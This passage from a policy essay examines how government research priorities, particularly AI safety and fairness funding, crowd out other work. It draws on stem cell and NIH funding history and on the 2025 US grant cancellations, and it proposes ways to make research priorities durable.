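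An honour for one scientist can similarly draw attention away from others working on the same subjects. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018) studied 393 American life scientists given prestigious appointments by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy private research organisation. They paired each older paper by someone else on the same subjects with an unrelated paper from the same issue of the same journal. Citations to the two groups had followed the same trend until the appointment. Afterwards, scientists cited the related papers about 7% less often than the comparison papers would suggest, and the gap kept widening.

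The neighbouring papers were already in print, so the appointment cannot have made them worse. Perhaps readers began to treat the winner's paper as the standard reference and stopped looking for others. Reschke and colleagues also found that other scientists left the winner's area for other topics. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew*, found only a small and brief rise in citations to the winners' earlier papers, so some of the attention seems to have left the subject altogether.

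This loss of citations seems to conflict with the finding of Jin and colleagues that topics grow after a prize. Both can be true, because Jin's team counted new papers on a topic and Reschke's team counted citations to old ones. Many newcomers may enter a topic, cite the winner and ignore everyone else who worked on it earlier. The loss also depended on how new and how prominent the field was, and in some circumstances citations increased instead.

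A minister's praise for a particular laboratory is something like a prize. Praising the research question, or several groups that disagree about the answer, should do less harm to other researchers working on similar topics.

### Approaches within the favoured topic

There is less evidence that an official priority crowds out research approaches. American universities' nanotechnology patents narrowed, for example, although relabelling may explain some of this. In AI safety, interpretability has hundreds of conference papers and AI control has nine. No one has shown that governments caused this imbalance, and the American plan that names both topics dates only from 2025.

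Suppose a ministry invites proposals to explain what large language models do. Teams that explain existing models can apply at once, but those who want to build models that people can understand from the start, as Cynthia Rudin recommends, have to argue that the call covers them. After a few rounds there are more reviewers, students and software tools for explaining existing models, and even a neutral panel will find those proposals stronger.

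Original work can also be crowded out when the choice is left to scientists. Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses such work, but thought this was justified to keep out cranks. Weinberg suggested putting people from neighbouring fields on every panel. An interpretability panel might include a neuroscientist and a computer security researcher, who have no stake in any one method and can ask whether the results would be useful to anyone outside the field.

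### Present harms and catastrophic risks

In AI, the dispute over crowding out is mostly between people who study the harm AI does now and people who study the catastrophes it might cause. The first group works on problems such as biased hiring software, false arrests after a mistaken face match, and the low pay of workers who label disturbing images. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that the letter's talk of hypothetical risks drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

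Critics argue that officials have little time, and a minister who spends a summit discussing runaway machines can't use it to discuss hiring software. They also argue that if the danger comes from a future machine with a will of its own, the companies that sell today's systems look more like expert advisers than the people responsible.

Researchers who worry about catastrophes answer that some mistakes cannot be undone, so the research has to come first. Someone who loses a job because of a biased program can at least complain to a court or a regulator, but nobody can sue over a disaster that has not happened yet.

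Another complaint about crowding out is that most of the money for "trustworthy AI" goes to work on the reliability and fairness of ordinary systems. Only two of the NSF's eleven safe-AI projects dealt mainly with generative AI. An official who sees "safety" in a programme's title may believe that someone is working on severe risks when hardly anyone is.

The two complaints are compatible. Catastrophe can dominate the speeches while robotics gets the grants, and then both groups have reason to feel neglected.

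*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other present harms, which concerned them more to begin with. This is good evidence against the claim that the public can only worry about one thing at a time. It does not show what happens to research, where grant budgets are limited and funding one topic leaves less money for others.

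Evidence about research is weaker. Between 2019 and 2025, the three leading machine-learning conferences increased their annual output of safety papers by 735 and of all other papers by about 8,800, so research outside safety did not shrink overall. Work on bias or accountability could still have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have.

*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. If the two groups have different skills and colleagues, a safety grant is unlikely to draw many people out of ethics. But the figure would be the same if people had switched communities and then found new co-authors.

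A better test is possible because the classifier used for the conference count also has a category for ethics and fairness. An analyst could check whether that category's share fell as safety's rose, and whether the same authors moved between them. For American authors, the analyst would have to separate out the effect of grants cancelled for political reasons, which would reduce research on bias whatever happened to safety.

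### How large the safety programmes are

The NSF invests over $700 million a year in AI research. Its programme on safe AI had a planned budget of $10 million a year, of which Open Philanthropy paid a quarter. Even if the NSF had taken its whole share from other AI projects, those projects would have lost about 1% of their funding.

| Programme | Announced amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million over two years | Safety |
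| AI Forge | $40 million, period not stated | Interpretability, control, robustness |
| NSF regional computing hubs | $100 million | Computing for researchers and teachers |
| Genesis Mission, first awards | Perhaps $140–210 million for nine months | AI as a tool for science and energy |

In July 2026 the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for using AI in science, made 278 awards, 168 of them to universities. The University of Wisconsin–Madison won five, worth $500,000 to $750,000 each (UW–Madison, 2026). If the other awards were of similar size, this round came to an estimated seven to ten times the entire budget of the NSF's safety programme.

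Genesis is therefore more likely to crowd out safety than the other way round. The department said its call drew the largest response in its history. One of the Wisconsin projects will pay two computer scientists to make AI run better on supercomputers, and researchers with those skills could also work on safety. Researchers who would rather choose their own topics can still apply to the NSF, which has opened twelve calls for foundational research worth more than $1.5 billion in total, according to ExecutiveGov.

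Weinberg said that only "Big Science" has to justify itself by criteria from outside the field, while research that is cheap enough needs only competent researchers and a field that is ready for progress. AI safety research gets about 1% of one agency's AI budget, so it seems small enough to be exempt from the outside criteria.

But safety's share of the NSF budget understates how many researchers it attracts. Safety accounts for 8.3% of the 2026 conference papers counted so far, many times its share of NSF money. Companies, private funders and other countries pay for much of that work, so the NSF can hardly be responsible for whatever research the work displaced.

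Redirecting a small total amount of money can also hit one group of researchers hard. If an agency took $10 million a year from a $40 million programme on proving software correct, that programme would lose a quarter of its budget, and the people who lost their grants would be among those best able to work on safety.

### Limiting the loss

A ministry can do most to limit the loss before it announces a priority. It should ask the legislature for new money and say publicly which budget will shrink if none arrives. It should also record what neighbouring programmes fund. In the argument over biodefence, microbiologists had to reconstruct earlier years' funding from a public database that NIAID then called unsuitable for the purpose. If both sides had agreed on a count the year before, they would have had much less to argue about.

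The ministry can limit the priority to work that others will not fund. Before each funding call, staff could ask the main AI companies what they already fund and check the answers against published papers, because companies benefit when the public pays instead. This would exclude work that makes a product easier to sell but would probably keep comparisons between rival companies' models.

If people are scarcer than money, the budget should grow only as fast as the supply of capable teams. In the example above, four new safety projects in the first year would have used up the spare teams without taking any from other research. The remaining money could fund doctoral places, which add new researchers instead of moving existing ones from other fields, though the first students will take about five years to finish.

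A call for proposals can protect the range of approaches by specifying the result and leaving the method open. A ministry that wants to know when a model's answers are false can accept proposals to inspect the model, to test it from outside or to build a different kind of model. It might also reserve a tenth of the money for the proposals reviewers disagree about most, since ranking by average score tends to eliminate them.

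## What happens when the government changes its priorities

A doctorate takes about five years and an American presidential term lasts four, so a student who picks a topic because the government has endorsed it will see at least one presidential election before finishing. Researchers know this when they decide whether to trust an endorsement.

### Why researchers wait

A researcher who changes topic cannot recover the time and effort spent switching if the government later loses interest. One who waits until after the next election misses only the first few years of benefits.

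Take the lecturer in the earlier example, who would lose 12 months of work by switching. The other numbers here are invented too. Until the election, the new topic is worth 4 months of work more than the old one. After the election it is worth another 30 months if the next government keeps the priority. If the government drops it, the lecturer goes back to the old topic and gains nothing further. With *q* as the chance that the priority survives,

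value of moving now = 4 + 30*q* − 12

value of waiting = *q* × (30 − 12)

| Chance that the priority survives | Moving now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19 months | 16.2 months | Move now |
| 50% | 7 months | 9 months | Wait |
| 20% | −2 months | 3.6 months | Wait |

At even odds the move would pay, and the lecturer should still put it off. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the condition for moving now:

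4 > (1 − *q*) × 12

The lecturer therefore moves only if the priority has a better than two-in-three chance of surviving. The 30 months don't affect this threshold, because a lecturer who waits can collect them too. So promising bigger budgets in the distant future won't hurry anyone, unless people expect the best places to be taken if they wait. A government can speed people up by offering more before the election, making the switch easier or making the priority more likely to last.

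A doctoral student who would lose only 5 months of work by switching to a priority topic should switch if the priority has a better than one in five chance of lasting. A priority that seems unlikely to last therefore attracts mostly students and people who already work on related topics, and the students have the least to fall back on if it ends.

Stem cell scientists have reported this kind of waiting. In 2010 a judge temporarily stopped federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and Levine (2011), in *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research*, surveyed American scientists about the effects. Of 370 respondents, 50 were delaying plans for such research and 34 were moving away from it, according to California Healthline's *Survey*. Scientists who were angry about the ruling may have exaggerated the harm it did them, and those who planned to leave the field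 may not have left. But published papers show the effects of an earlier dispute over the same cells.

### Stem cells after 2001

In 1998, scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos, so public funding became a political issue. The Clinton administration invited grant applications in 2000. The Bush administration put the applications on hold, then announced a compromise in August 2001 that let federal money pay for research on existing cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. The policy did not restrict money from states, companies or donors.

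In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured what happened next by counting how many papers each year cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, with separate counts for authors in the United States and elsewhere. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both subjects in 1998, and nobody had restricted research on RNA interference, so it could serve as the comparison group for a difference-in-differences estimate.

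| Years | American stem cell papers, relative to what the comparison predicts |
|---|---|
| 2001 | −51% |
| 2002–2003 | −59% |
| 2004–2007 | −29% |

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant, but the recovery was uneven. Output fell by about 33% on average at the 25 leading universities and about 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities had almost fully recovered after 2003. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

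Rich universities could raise money elsewhere. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. But scientists had to keep privately funded work on new cell lines physically separate from anything federally funded. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute complained in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that the work took time and resources from other things and said "I'm limiting my effort in this field". State money came too late to start the recovery, because the first state to fund research projects, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005.

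The timing suggests that uncertainty about policy caused some of the decline. A paper in this field took six months to a year from start to publication, so scientists had begun most of the work published in 2001 before Bush announced his policy. Furman and colleagues suggest that the close election of 2000 had already made scientists cautious. This is possible, but 16 founding papers are a small sample, and a fall of half in the first year seems large for an effect of caution.

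The result also depends on the comparison. When Furman and colleagues used research on animal and adult stem cells instead of RNA interference, American work on human embryonic cells fell behind only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because scientists could switch from human to mouse cells. But switching would have made the gap look larger by raising American output on mouse cells, and the gap was smaller. Either the dispute put Americans off stem cells in general, or other countries were already catching up across the whole field.

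*Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* looked at later years and found no decline in the American share of papers. It accepts that the policy may have delayed research after 2001, so the two studies mostly agree that the loss was temporary.

AI safety research has some of the same protection, because companies and foundations already pay for much of it. Research on whether hiring software treats women fairly has fewer rich backers, and some of the companies that could pay for it sell the software. Losing public money would probably do more lasting harm to this research than to AI safety research.

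### A budget that doubles and then stops

A government can also disappoint researchers by holding their funding flat after a period of growth. Between 1998 and 2003 the United States doubled the annual budget of the NIH from about $14 billion to $27 billion. It then kept the budget nearly flat, and by 2007 inflation had reduced its value to 6.6% below the 2004 level, or lower still if adjusted for the rising prices of biomedical research.

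Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, explain why a plateau hurts. The number of researchers in a year, *S*(*t*), is the number of newcomers, *I*(*t*), plus those who stay from the year before:

*S*(*t*) = *I*(*t*) + (1 − *d*) × *S*(*t* − 1)

where *d* is the share who leave each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 1,000 researchers, 5% leave each year, and the government wants 1,500 within five years. The field needs 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth. In the sixth year it needs only 75, to replace those who leave. More than half of the openings disappear although the government has kept its promise and cut nothing. If the same growth took ten years, openings would fall from about 122 to 75.

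Students who entered during the boom then compete for places in the plateau. The NIH's main grants for individual researchers became much harder to win:

| | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from people without an earlier NIH grant | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Grants to them | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from people with an earlier grant | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Grants to them | 5,730 | 4,677 |
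| Success rate | 35.1% | 23.6% |

As grants fell, worried researchers submitted more applications. Only 7.9% of new proposals won funding on first submission in 2006, down from 17% in 2003. Rewriting a rejected proposal could delay a project by a year.

Experienced researchers' success rate fell by a slightly larger proportion than newcomers'. Newcomers were still worse off, mainly because a professor who loses one grant may have another, while a new lecturer without a first grant may have to close the laboratory. More people were also waiting behind them for permanent posts, because laboratories had hired many more postdoctoral researchers during the boom but universities had created few such posts.

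Freeman and Van Reenen had no comparison group, and some of these problems are older than the doubling. The average age of scientists winning their first main NIH grant rose from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005, which they attribute largely to how laboratories are organised. But the arithmetic of the plateau does not depend on any of that, and it applies to a ministry that announces hundreds of AI safety fellowships in one year. Industry would absorb more AI graduates than it does biologists, so fewer would be unemployed, but universities would still lose them.

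### The changes of 2025

Governments changed their vocabulary, staff and grants on AI within a few months. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On 23 January he signed a new one directing agencies to look for existing policies that were barriers to American leadership in AI.

Britain followed in February, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) noted that the old institute had spent part of its effort on social risks such as bias and misinformation. The government said the renamed one would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A Conservative government had founded the institute, and the Labour government that renamed it kept it open. Five months after the change of name, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which suggests that it was still interested in keeping AI under control.

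The American institute was in more trouble. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, which was reportedly preparing to lay off 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. Many of the planned cuts were in a semiconductor programme. Axios (2025) noted that other agencies had dismissed staff and then brought them back, so the plan does not show how many people left. Even so, a doctoral student deciding where to apply would have read about it. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the savings would be "trivial" compared with the harm to national security.

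In early March, NIST sent a new research agreement to the institute's partners, a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told scientists in the agreement to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. In the previous version, NIST had encouraged them to find and correct discrimination by AI models on grounds such as sex, race, age and income. In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

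The consortium's stated purpose has changed twice since 2023:

| Date | What the consortium's work should promote |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| May 2026 | "the development and use of AI" |
| October 2026 | "the development of super intelligence" |

The May 2026 wording comes from the notice in which NIST (2026) dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name. The last change followed the order to say "super intelligence". The planned work has changed less than the table suggests. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six working groups, including one on risks and impacts and one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. NIST still asks new members for expertise in explainability and interpretability. It is unclear whether the members' research has changed, because FedScoop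 found no public record of the consortium's meetings or results.

### Grants that ended early

The NSF's cancellations did more direct damage. On 18 April 2025 the agency announced new priorities, and its director said it would no longer support research to combat "misinformation". Within days, the NSF cancelled more than 400 grants. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) put their value at about $328 million, while the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, claimed the figure was $233 million for 402 grants.

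By late May, the NSF had terminated more than 1,700 grants, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). About 800 were in science education and nearly 300 in the social sciences, so AI research was not the main target. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* counted more than 3,800 NSF and NIH grants that the government ended or froze that year, with about $3 billion unspent.

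There appears to be no public count of cancelled grants on AI fairness. The journalist Steven Lee Myers (2025) reported scores of cancelled grants on misinformation in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*. One project, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was to build a tool for detecting AI-fabricated videos and photos. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching people about AI more than a year before the grant was due to end. Fiesler told Zimmer and Miller (2025) that the project had seemed "totally safe", and suspected that the word "misinformation" in the summary was to blame. A postdoctoral researcher quoted by Eos lost a two-year fellowship on online misinformation after eight months.

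Scientific and educational organisations sued in June. In the complaint, their legal representative, Democracy Forward (2025), said the NSF had given no advance notice and had not accused anyone of breaking the terms of a grant. The agency's stated reason was that the awards no longer served its priorities.

In September a federal judge, Jia Cobb, refused to halt the cancellation of about 1,600 NSF grants, worth more than $1 billion, while the case went on. This was an early ruling and left at least part of the lawsuit alive, according to E&E News' *Trump’s NSF wins early legal dispute over canceled grants*. But Cobb quoted a federal regulation that lets an agency end a grant "if an award no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". Winning in court may not bring certainty either. A researcher whose grant was due to be reinstated under another ruling told AIP, a physics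 organisation, that she had "no idea" whether the remaining four years of money would arrive.

In the example of the lecturer, the gain before the election was certain. These cancellations make even that gain doubtful, because the government can cancel an award partway through. An executive order of August 2025 also told agencies to have senior political appointees review new grants and to seek terms that let the government end a grant whenever it chooses.

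In its July 2025 Action Plan, the government endorsed interpretability, control and robustness as matters of national security. It also asked NIST to consider formal guidelines for evaluating deepfakes, to keep fabricated recordings from misleading courts. A few months earlier, the NSF had cancelled the Rochester project on detecting fabricated recordings. The government now welcomed work on much the same technical problem as a way to protect evidence, after rejecting it as a defence against misinformation.

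### What researchers did about it

Climate and medical researchers responded to political pressure partly by editing their summaries and sometimes by changing the studies themselves. There seems to be no comparable study of AI researchers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the administration's policy a "witch hunt in academia" and warned that scientists would go abroad, but his warning doesn't show how many have left.

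The continued rise in safety papers is weak evidence about how researchers respond to losing official support, because technical safety research never lost that support for long. Fairness research would be a better test of that response.

An analyst could adapt the method that Furman and colleagues used for stem cells. They would choose founding papers on AI fairness from before 2025 and founding papers on a subject the government left alone, such as privacy, then compare how often American and foreign authors cited each group. Citations have an advantage over keywords because a researcher who stops writing "fairness" in summaries will probably still cite the papers the work depends on, unless they fear that the citations will also draw attention.

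### Making a priority last

Longer awards reduce the value of waiting because they guarantee more of the benefit in advance. If a longer grant raised the lecturer's certain gain from 4 months to 8, the lecturer would move at any odds better than one in three. But longer awards also leave fewer places for new applicants. A programme that spends $10 million a year supports 50 researchers at $200,000 each. About 12 places become free each year with four-year awards, but only about six with eight-year awards. A question about AI may also be out of date long before the eighth year.

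A long award does little to protect research from a change in priorities if the agency can cancel it at will. Paying a university in advance, for example by endowing a professorship, gives better protection. But the government then has little power to stop funding poor work, and a legislature that sets budgets every year may refuse to commit so much money at once.

Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each grant that universities would save to support researchers when budgets level off. A 5% reserve would mean funding roughly one fewer project in every twenty. They admit the results are hard to predict. Increasing funding slowly from the start is cheaper, although ministers who want a large announcement may not like it.

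Several funders can make support more reliable than any one alone. If two funders each have an independent 50% chance of staying, and either could keep the laboratory going, the chance that at least one stays is 75%. That is enough to persuade the lecturer, who needed a two-in-three chance. *Science, interrupted*, a study of delays in NIH funding, found that delays reduced research activity and that holding more grants helped. It mentions that David Cheresh, a prominent cancer researcher, said uncertainty at the NIH affected his willingness to hire.

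The calculation assumes that the funders decide independently, but private donors may lose interest in a subject at the same time as the government, or avoid one that has become politically dangerous. Researchers with several funders also have to write more applications and reports, and company money raises the concerns about influence discussed earlier. Leading universities find extra funders most easily, as they did after 2001, so a ministry that relies on this remedy should expect the field to concentrate at those universities.

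**Funders in several countries** are less likely to change course together, because their countries hold separate elections. The number of stem cell papers with foreign co-authors recovered quickly. Britain's Alignment Project already has funders from several countries. But a minister may struggle to explain to taxpayers why their money supports a laboratory in another country, and security rules can restrict cooperation, as they do in AI Forge. Governments also copy one another, and the British and American institutes both dropped "Safety" from their names within four months.

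**Wording that more than one party can support** costs the least money. Interpretability appeared in official plans before and after the change of president, and a security argument probably helped keep it there. But arguing from security changes what the endorsement covers. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy notes that safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an attacker. An autopilot that misreads a sensor is unsafe even if nobody has tampered with it.

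A security priority fits research on cyberattacks, weapons and stolen models well. It leaves little room for research on a hiring program that marks down women, a benefits system that nobody can appeal against or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Much accountability research concerns such cases, and often the government itself has to answer for the harm. A security priority can also narrow who does the research, because defence money may come with limits on foreign staff and some academics will not take it.

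A ministry that wants to keep these subjects could endorse them separately, in terms that a different set of politicians can accept. Checking whether software makes the same decision about two identical applicants can appeal to people who care about discrimination and to people who distrust officials. Two modest endorsements, each with its own supporters, are better than one that defines "security" broadly enough to cover hiring software, because the next government can easily narrow the definition.

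A law is harder to reverse than a speech or an executive order. In *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011), Levine recommends a clear legal basis for federal funding. Congress gave the genome ethics programme such a basis in 1993, and its funding continued under presidents of both parties after the genome project had ended. In AI, groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of others asked Congress to make the American safety institute permanent before Trump took office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Congress had not done so when the new administration renamed the institute.

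Passing a law takes time and votes, and the final compromise may leave out the most disputed parts. A law also protects a bad priority as firmly as a good one. Voters are entitled to elect a government that wants different research, so it might be better for a law to protect the researchers than the topic. It could guarantee that anyone who has started a funded doctorate or fellowship can finish it, whatever the next government funds. That would cost a few years of stipends after each change of policy and remove much of the risk for the first students to enter a newly favoured field.
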